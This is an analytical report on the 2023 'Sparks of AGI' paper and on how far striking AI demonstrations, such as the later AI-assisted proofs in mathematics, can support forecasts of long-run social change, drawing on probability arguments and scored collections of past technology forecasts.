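# "Sparks of AGI" claims as a guide to long-run civilisational change

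## What the "Sparks of AGI" paper claimed and what a forecast of social change requires

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* is a 155-page paper that fourteen Microsoft researchers released in March 2023. It describes their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 system and argues that GPT-4 was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a person. People have made similar claims about many AI results since. It is easy to confuse whether such claims correctly predicted what AI would be able to do with whether they correctly predicted what society would do with it.

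GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. David Kestenbaum, who interviewed the Microsoft team for This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth* in 2023, compares this to a phone that suggests "late" after someone types "Sorry, I'm gonna be home". The model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Nobody programs it with rules about eggs, law or geometry. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in the same month as the paper, but Microsoft, a close partner with $13 billion invested in OpenAI, had been trying it out since the previous September.

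Definitions of AGI vary. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the common one, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Microsoft team, quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), wanted broad capabilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. For forecasting, a workable definition is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do.

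### The tests

Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, explained the team's approach in March 2023 on *AI Frontiers*, a podcast from his employer, Microsoft Research. The team wanted tasks that could not have appeared in GPT-4's training text. One of the earliest, according to a New York Times report from that May, reprinted in the Khaleej Times, was to write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is ancient and would have been in any model's training text, but the rhyme was new, and Bubeck found the result hard to reconcile with his idea of what he was talking to.

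Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. In the answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier system, the nail balanced on the bottle and the eggs went on top of the nail. In GPT-4's answer, the book lay flat with the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and the laptop rested on the eggs, followed by the bottle and the nail.

In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in mathematical papers, assuming that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online. The code produced a crude but recognisable animal, with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn, so the team deleted the lines that drew the horn, turned the figure to face the other way, gave the code to a fresh session and asked GPT-4 to add the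 horn back. It put the horn on the head. This was the closest thing to a control in the team's accounts, and it makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply copied a finished drawing.

GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. On the Amazon questions it scored higher than every human user of the website that hosted them. Bubeck himself thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could now hire GPT-4. People who design job interviews assume that the candidate will remember what happened the day before, and GPT-4 would not.

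Bubeck had other reasons to distrust ready-made tests. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so GPT-4 might have been trained on any published benchmark (a standard set of scored questions) together with its answers. Google had hidden an identifying code in its BIG-bench collection to detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck also found the existing benchmarks too easy, including the medical licensing and bar exams. Benchmarks also work poorly for open-ended tasks, since a film review that differs from the reference answer may be better or worse than it.

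These are good reasons for inventing new tasks, and such tasks can establish capability, meaning what a system can do at least sometimes and under favourable conditions. But they lack a benchmark's fixed list of questions and count of failures, so they are poor evidence of reliability, meaning how consistently the system does a task correctly in ordinary use.

### What Bubeck conceded and what he expected

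Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 started every session with no memory of earlier ones and could not easily learn anything new. A user who explained a piece of software to it one day would have to explain it again the next. He thought a system with memory and learning would deserve the name AGI in capital letters.

GPT-4 was also weak at planning. A person asked which single digit to change in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to get a certain new total would try the candidates in turn. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and then justified it once the mistake was part of the text it was continuing. It also stated falsehoods with confidence, such as that the McDonald's at Seattle airport was at gate C2. Bubeck advised users to check its output and said it was not fit for critical work.

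He saw new knowledge as the clearest frontier. GPT-4 could not prove theorems that mathematicians did not already know how to prove, though later systems have done so. He thought this plausible at the time, and wondered how people would react if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer could check but no human could follow.

In "Sparks of AGI", the team wrote that progress towards AGI did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect, that it came close to doing everything a human can do, or that it had goals of its own. Maximilian Schreiner quotes this disclaimer at length in his 2023 news article *Artificial General Intelligence*.

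Even so, Bubeck recalled that when he saw the unicorn, he thought that "this is really going to change the world dramatically". He had reason to think progress was fast, because as a doctoral student he had guessed that machines might beat people at Go by the end of the 2010s and handle language perhaps twenty years later, and both had happened within the decade. But he added that nobody knew whether the acceleration would continue.

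His colleague Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who had begun as a sceptic, went further. Eldan told This American Life that he felt like an engineer seeing a working steam engine for the first time, and concluded that "there is just no way the world is not going to change". His argument rests almost entirely on that comparison, which leaves out who would buy the engine and what they would have to rebuild around it.

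### First reception

Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that its introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal, and says it may not meet scientific standards. The choice of title gives his criticism some support. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told the New York Times that they were unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

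Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that such systems were powerful but doubted that anyone had shown that the text they generate comes from something like human reasoning or common sense. She said that people, including experts, anthropomorphise any complicated machine, and she thought it was wrong to frame the matter as a constant contest between AI and humans.

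In his 2023 essay *The Sparks of AGI?*, Gary Marcus asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. More seriously, he objected that outsiders could not test the paper's claim. Without the training data, scientists cannot tell whether a solution is new or memorized. Outsiders also could not repeat the experiments, because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that it described as more powerful than the public one, and that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation. OpenAI has since withdrawn the public version as well.

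Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the two sides largely agreed about what GPT-4 did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. That fits much of the dispute, though not Marcus's part in it. Aguilera Briones also tested a stronger claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on human psychometric tests or on the speed of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

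A better measure of AI ability would still leave open how society will change. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored AI systems on ten broad abilities drawn from the theory behind human intelligence tests, with 100% meaning AGI. Marcus was a co-author. GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, a gap Bubeck had identified in 2023. But Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

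### From a demonstration to a changed civilisation

In this report, a Sparks-style claim is an inference from a few striking demonstrations to general ability, and from there to large social change. The Microsoft team made the second step mostly in interviews, though they also wrote in the paper of a paradigm shift in computer science "and beyond". To be civilisational, a change must last for decades and affect growth, the role of human labour, institutions or culture. A year of excitement would not qualify, nor would a profitable new industry that left the rest of life unchanged.

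In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the stages between a technical advance and its effects. Invention means developing new methods, such as large language models, and innovation means making products that people can use. Adoption and diffusion follow, and each stage has its own speed. In a legal example from a review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to take up the tool en masse is diffusion.

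Stretched to cover a Sparks-style claim from end to end, the legal example has seven stages:

1. Demonstration: the model answers a hard legal question while a researcher watches.
2. General capability: it can also handle the wide run of questions, legal and otherwise, that nobody picked for the occasion.
3. Reliable product: a company builds a research tool that lawyers can depend on without redoing the work themselves.
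4. Adoption: firms buy the tool and their staff use it.
5. Reorganised work: firms change who does research, how they train junior lawyers and how they charge clients.
6. Changed economy: enough firms in enough industries do the same for national figures on output, wages or employment to move.
7. Changed institutions and culture: courts, schools, professions and everyday habits settle into a different form.

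Researchers have measures for several of these stages. The automation rate measures the step from capability to dependable work. It is the share of test projects on which an AI's work is judged at least as good as the paid professional's. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions and the reorganisation this requires, covers the fourth and fifth stages and continues into the later ones. For the sixth, economists look at total factor productivity, which is output growth that extra labour or capital does not explain. A technology that reaches this stage across most of the economy and prompts further inventions on the way is called a general-purpose technology. Steam, electricity and computing are examples, and each took decades to get there.

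The later stages depend on much besides the model. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a sequel from May 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan call the link between a system's properties and its social impact tenuous. Companies have to develop products and train workers, organisations have to change, and laws and norms have to allow the new use. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They also respond to Eldan's comparison by arguing that if steam power had been enough for an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one.

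A predicted date for AGI is therefore a poor basis for forecasting social change. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that AGI has become a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and that current systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. She advises anyone who expects a sudden change to name the concrete milestone that would trigger it and explain why.

### Multiplying the links

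Suppose that a forecaster grants the move from demonstration to general capability. Five links remain, from general capability to a reliable product and so on down to changed institutions and culture. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. A person can think every step likely and still have to think the outcome unlikely. The answer is also very sensitive to the inputs: at 90% per link it is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%.

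In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) forecast whether AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less would be in large-scale use by 2043. They listed ten necessary steps and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, from 16% for getting the running cost below $25 an hour to 95% for avoiding a severe depression. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.4%. They admit that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that theirs would be unfair if it overlooked parallel routes to the same end or used probabilities that were not conditional. They believe they avoided both errors.

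Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people seldom avoid errors when they forecast by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, and he calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by listing six hurdles at 50% each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's arithmetic then implied a 25% chance, while the figure on prediction markets was 74%. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster supposed, so the estimated chances of clearing the last two should rise. People find it hard to raise them enough when they only imagine the early successes. Yudkowsky adds that people drift towards middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look improbable by adding stages.

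The error can be large. Suppose each of the five links, taken on its own, has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 33% if they are independent, but 80% if they always hold or fail together. A separate path to the same end also raises the total. If that path has a 20% chance and is independent of the first, it lifts 33% to about 46%. Fully automated AI research, one of the milestones on Toner's list, might be such a path. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it, but they concede that self-improving AI could have some abrupt effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow.

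Researchers disagree about how closely the steps depend on one another in the case of AI. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle awkward cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks whether more capable systems might instead carry over what they learn from areas where data is plentiful. If they can, one advance would make several steps easier at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, expect success at the early steps to make some later ones harder, because they think the odds of war and restrictive regulation will rise once AGI exists.

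Yudkowsky had held up Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy, which seems fair. Multiplying the probabilities is correct when they are conditional and the list of routes is complete, but those conditions are hard to meet.

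Forecasters usually estimate the links after general capability from a reference class, the set of past cases to which they compare a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity, computing and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI will go the way of past technologies, since a new kind of technology might also start slowly. A forecaster who accepts that objection can put less weight on the historical figures, but needs other evidence for the later links.

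## What demonstrations show about capability

The calculation with five links assumed that a striking demonstration shows general capability. That is often doubtful, because the audience sees only what somebody chose to show. Suppose a system can do 5% of the hard tasks in some field, and a team tries fifty of them at random. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. So the team will very probably have a remarkable result to publish, and that result would look much the same if the system could do 80% of the tasks.

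### Missing failures, leaked answers and human exams

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom built a test that avoids this problem, described in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Five AI systems had one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. These scores may understate mathematical ability because the systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and a system can find a sound argument but fail to express it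 in Lean.

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of roughly 9%, or 6% counting only the problems OpenAI says it solved completely. Someone who has heard only about the 372 will overestimate the model's chance of solving the next problem. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the results, which makes it hard to judge how much people steered the rest. In August the company had announced ten earlier results, each costing less than $2,000. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) noted then that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

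In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports the results for all of them. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

Test questions can also leak into training data. GPT-4's training data included the BIG-bench questions, so its score on them would have meant little. To avoid this problem, the organisers of First Proof, a 2026 challenge, used research questions that they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten questions. Open problems offer similar protection, since there is no complete solution to copy. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution may still just rearrange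 known techniques, and that experts can take a long time to tell this from a new idea.

Another weakness of exams written for people is that examiners can infer much less from a machine's score than from a person's. An exam tests a small sample of what matters, and the examiner assumes that anyone who does well on it also has the related skills. A person who can solve Olympiad problems can be expected to add two numbers, but Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could solve problems at that level and still make primary-school mistakes in addition. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, noticed the same unevenness in the models of 2025, which mixed subtle and original ideas with basic errors that hardly any trained person would make.

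Outsiders could not repeat the GPT-4 experiments, and they cannot repeat later ones that used unreleased models. Proofs written in Lean, a formal proof language, solve part of this problem because anyone can check them without access to the model that wrote them. Checking a proof confirms that the theorem is true but doesn't show how often the model fails.

### The first-step fallacy

Even a genuine success on a fair task does not show how far a system will progress. In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first step fallacy" for the belief that limited early success shows a project will eventually succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus repeatedly used this argument against AI research, pointing out that climbing a hill does not assure anyone that they will reach the sky if they keep going.

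An early success doesn't guarantee that a research programme will reach its goal, because it may later face obstacles that didn't arise in the early work. How much the success should change a forecast depends on how often programmes that later fail have similar successes. If 90% of the programmes that eventually reach their goal have an impressive early result, and 60% of those that stall have one too, such a result raises the chance of reaching the goal from 50% to only 60%. If just 10% of the stalled programmes had one, the chance would rise to 90%. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find, which is a good reason to be modest about what any single demonstration shows.

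The fallacy is equally poor evidence that an obstacle exists, so anyone claiming one needs separate evidence. Dreyfus sometimes named a specific obstacle. According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a mocking reply by the AI researcher Seymour Papert, he argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since done.

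Language models continued to improve at mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023, came close to the world's best school pupils in 2025, and by August 2026 were solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. A sceptic in 2023 could fairly have said that a drawing of a unicorn did not guarantee this progress, but would have been wrong to predict that it would not happen.

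### Sudden jumps and long chains of steps

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that large language models have emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and which nobody can predict by extrapolating from those smaller models. If that were generally true, a surprising demonstration might be the only notice anyone got of a new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the apparent jumps in ability came mostly from how researchers scored the tests.

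Their argument concerns tasks in which every step has to be right, such as adding long numbers digit by digit. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability

p^k.

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of the whole task from 35% to 90%. Someone who sees only the final score will see the system go from mostly failing to mostly working, although each step has improved by just nine percentage points.

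| Chance of getting one step right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family of models. The ability seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew when they counted only fully correct answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the right one. Using more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The team also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

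The models in this dispute are long out of date, and the dispute is mostly history. Schaeffer and colleagues convincingly explained many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter. Exact matching gives an answer with one wrong digit no more credit than one that is wildly off, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI explains. That throws away information a forecaster could use. But a customer who needs the right total on an invoice can't use one that is nearly right either, so a system's usefulness can jump even when its accuracy per step rises smoothly.

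A system can be capable of a job without being reliable at it. With an independent 90% chance of success at each step, it completes a ten-step job about one time in three. A demonstrator who runs the job five times has an 88% chance of at least one success. The demonstrator can then truthfully report that the system can do the job, even though a customer who runs it every day will see it fail on most days.

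Steps in real work are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and this can greatly change how many jobs a system completes. Suppose a system gets every step right in half of all ten-step jobs, and gets each step right 80% of the time in the other half. Its average is still 90% per step, but it completes 55% of the jobs instead of the 35% expected if steps were independent. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes can complete even more.

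### The 2023 claim as a forecast

Bubeck's test for later models was whether they could prove new theorems, and his example was the Riemann hypothesis. He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the test as a probabilistic forecast, but it was concrete and he named it in advance.

The first claims that AI had solved open Erdős problems were premature. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found solutions already in the literature. "Open" on Bloom's website meant only that he knew of no solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of these years earlier. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped change about 100 more to solved in the months after October, mostly through an enhanced form of literature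 search. But in at least two cases, a model constructed an original proof with little human input.

Stronger results came in 2026. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had long objected to treating his list as a measure of AI progress, because many of its problems were obscure and could be solved with standard techniques. The unit distance conjecture was famous, and Adamczewski and Bloom call its solution, along with two others, a watershed. The Decoder reports that within a week human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. In July Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that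 others had verified it by the morning after he posted it.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can break down, so that a tiny part of an idealised fluid begins to move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that some 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, exchanged almost 5 million messages and found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Bubeck, now at OpenAI, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

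The agents relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI began its effort after hearing slightly inaccurate rumours that Alpöge and a colleague had already solved a Millennium Prize problem. So the result is good evidence of what such a system can do with a promising human strategy and a very large budget, but weaker evidence of what it can do without them.

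The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker version. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to require new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques OpenAI's proof used, told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

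On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of them compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He released no readable version. His attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem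 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

Three years and eight months after the podcast, Bubeck's scenario had come true in surprising detail, including the use of Lean and the absence of a human reader. However, he had wrongly expected the model to be GPT-5, and he had not mentioned a human guide.

As *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out, AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 problems on a list of the 500 most important open ones, though AI systems had drawn up that list. These successes are compatible with GPT-6 Astra's 3% because Bloom chose hard problems that AI had not yet solved and allowed $300 for each, while the successes include one that cost millions of dollars, and many of the failures went unreported.

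The Microsoft team's claim about capability held up well, and better than many of its critics expected. But this is only one successful inference, and the team was vague about timing. This success also doesn't cover some of what Bubeck wanted from an AGI, since a proof does not show that a system can remember last week's work or learn a new job while doing it.

### Limits that failed

Several weaknesses that people mistakenly treated as permanent did not last. A few years ago, djbinder recalls, people mocked leading models because they could not consistently multiply numbers. Bubeck accurately described GPT-4's poor planning and habit of justifying its own mistakes as very serious limitations for mathematics. In early 2026 Tao described the models as very good at finding low-hanging fruit in long lists of problems, but by the summer that description was out of date.

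Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, and found that most of the others were proofs of general statements. The release does not fit another suggestion, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, where a single lucky object settles the question.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula p^k to argue for a fixed limit. He said that models which write one word after another were doomed, because the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. The arithmetic is right if nothing catches errors. Without checking, a system would need an error rate of at most about one in 160 million lines to have a 90% chance of getting all 17 million lines right. No model has to be that accurate, because Lean rejects a faulty line and the model can try again.

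### Why mathematics may be a special case

LeCun's argument fails for proofs because a checker can verify them, and this reliance on a checker is the main reason for caution about other kinds of work. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem and its attempts are independent, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one valid proof. Lean can identify a valid proof without anyone reading the failed attempts. But if a law firm has fifty drafts of a contract, of which two or three are sound, a lawyer has to read them all and may still choose a bad one. Retrying makes up for a low success rate only where checking is easy and reliable.

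Before Lean proofs became common, an expert had to do the checking in mathematics as well. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove a 1983 conjecture about a method for finding the minimum of a function. He told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs that contained useful steps, so he kept the correct parts and fed them back in. Someone without his training could not have told which steps were correct. A simplified version took him about 12 hours over three days, and the full result took a few more days.

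Even within mathematics, AI does worse at what Lean cannot check, most clearly at explanation, as Alpöge's 250,000 pages suggest. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge on equations closely related to Navier–Stokes, called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at the same university, objected that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not answer the question "why?" at all. People can sometimes explain a proof afterwards, as Radziwiłł, Dunn and others began to do for the weaker version, but this takes scarce expert time.

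A proof checker also cannot determine whether a theorem has practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he had no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas. Software security shows a similar gap between discovery and its consequences. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), databases of known software flaws have grown considerably faster than databases of flaws that attackers exploit.

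A model that has learned to plan a long proof may get better at planning other things, and people can recast some tasks so that a program can check the result. But results in mathematics cannot show how far this extends to other work, since nearly every success came on problems where somebody could tell for certain whether the answer was right. Evidence of how well models handle contracts, diagnoses or management decisions has to come from tests on that work.

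## Scored collections of past technology forecasts

The Microsoft team was right about capability, but one success cannot show how often such forecasts come true. Grading every forecast in a long list, including forgotten ones, is a fairer test than picking out old predictions that look brilliant or foolish today. Several researchers have done this for forecasts from the 1940s to 2000. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% to about 76%, partly because they used very different grading rules.

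### The Year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list after the deadline. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "Not Yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast would fail if five experts gave it a 2 and the other three gave it a 3.

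About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than roughly 50% in every other field. The panel gave some of its best ratings to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication technologies were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper by 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. The nine fields average only eleven forecasts each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is wide.

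Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, on which they gave each forecast only a good chance, perhaps 65–90%, but they were overconfident on that reading too. He prefers the harsher reading because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That range reaches 83%, so they must have put the main list above that.

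Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston and a former colleague of Albright's, later graded the same 100 forecasts. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. The two gradings agree fairly well on the clear successes, but the overall success rate ranges from about half to three-quarters, depending on whether near misses count.

### Larger collections

Mullins (2018) graded a broader set of forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how much to rely on long-range forecasts. The forecasts came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation. Each looked at least ten years ahead, and together they covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins's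 team extracted 769 forecasts and determined the outcomes of 435.

A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The rate for the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* was similar, at 37.5%.

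Forecasts that extrapolated measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 17% of the time. This is consistent with Albright's explanation, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the difference may reflect that report more than expert forecasting in general.

Mullins's further conclusion that every method did better than an uninformed guess is too strong. She put an uninformed guess at 21%. The expert forecasts scored below that, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance.

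Another of her findings, that accuracy did not fall with distance, probably owes a lot to the 30% rule. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time and those of more than twenty years 36%. But the rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of seven years and a thirty-year forecast a window of 19. To estimate the success rate of a guess, Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely in any of 59 years, which makes the chance

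window ÷ 59.

That is 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a thirty-year one. By this standard, the ten-year forecasts did much better than guessing, while the longest ones did barely better.

The same firm had earlier studied about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and Fye and colleagues published that study in 2013. According to Mullins, it showed that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and that quantitative methods did best. The 2018 collection has no short-range forecasts, so it cannot be used to test whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead.

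The highest score is for military technology forecasts, whose average accuracy Kott and Perconti (2018) put at 0.76 in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which has a professional interest in such forecasts. Their figure is more than double Mullins's, but the military forecasters may have made easier forecasts or had more lenient graders, so they are not necessarily twice as good.

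### Why the scores are hard to use

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, published a survey of such work for Open Philanthropy. His main conclusion was that it is difficult to learn much of value from that work.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be graded against measurements.

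Forecasters also rarely give probabilities, so being right half the time could reflect good calibration at 50% confidence or severe overconfidence at 90%. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple trend extrapolation, to show how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster can get a high score just by predicting that the world's population will grow. Incentives to be accurate were weak too, since most of the organisations behind these forecasts seem to have had no plan to check them. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever checked those forecasts.

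Muehlhauser points out that Mullins graded every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, so a forecast could fail even if it was close to right for its target year. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the forecast failed because employment had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. A 1975 forecast about NASA's ground stations in 1985 failed because it had already been true in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study, and he is not convinced by its model of a random guess.

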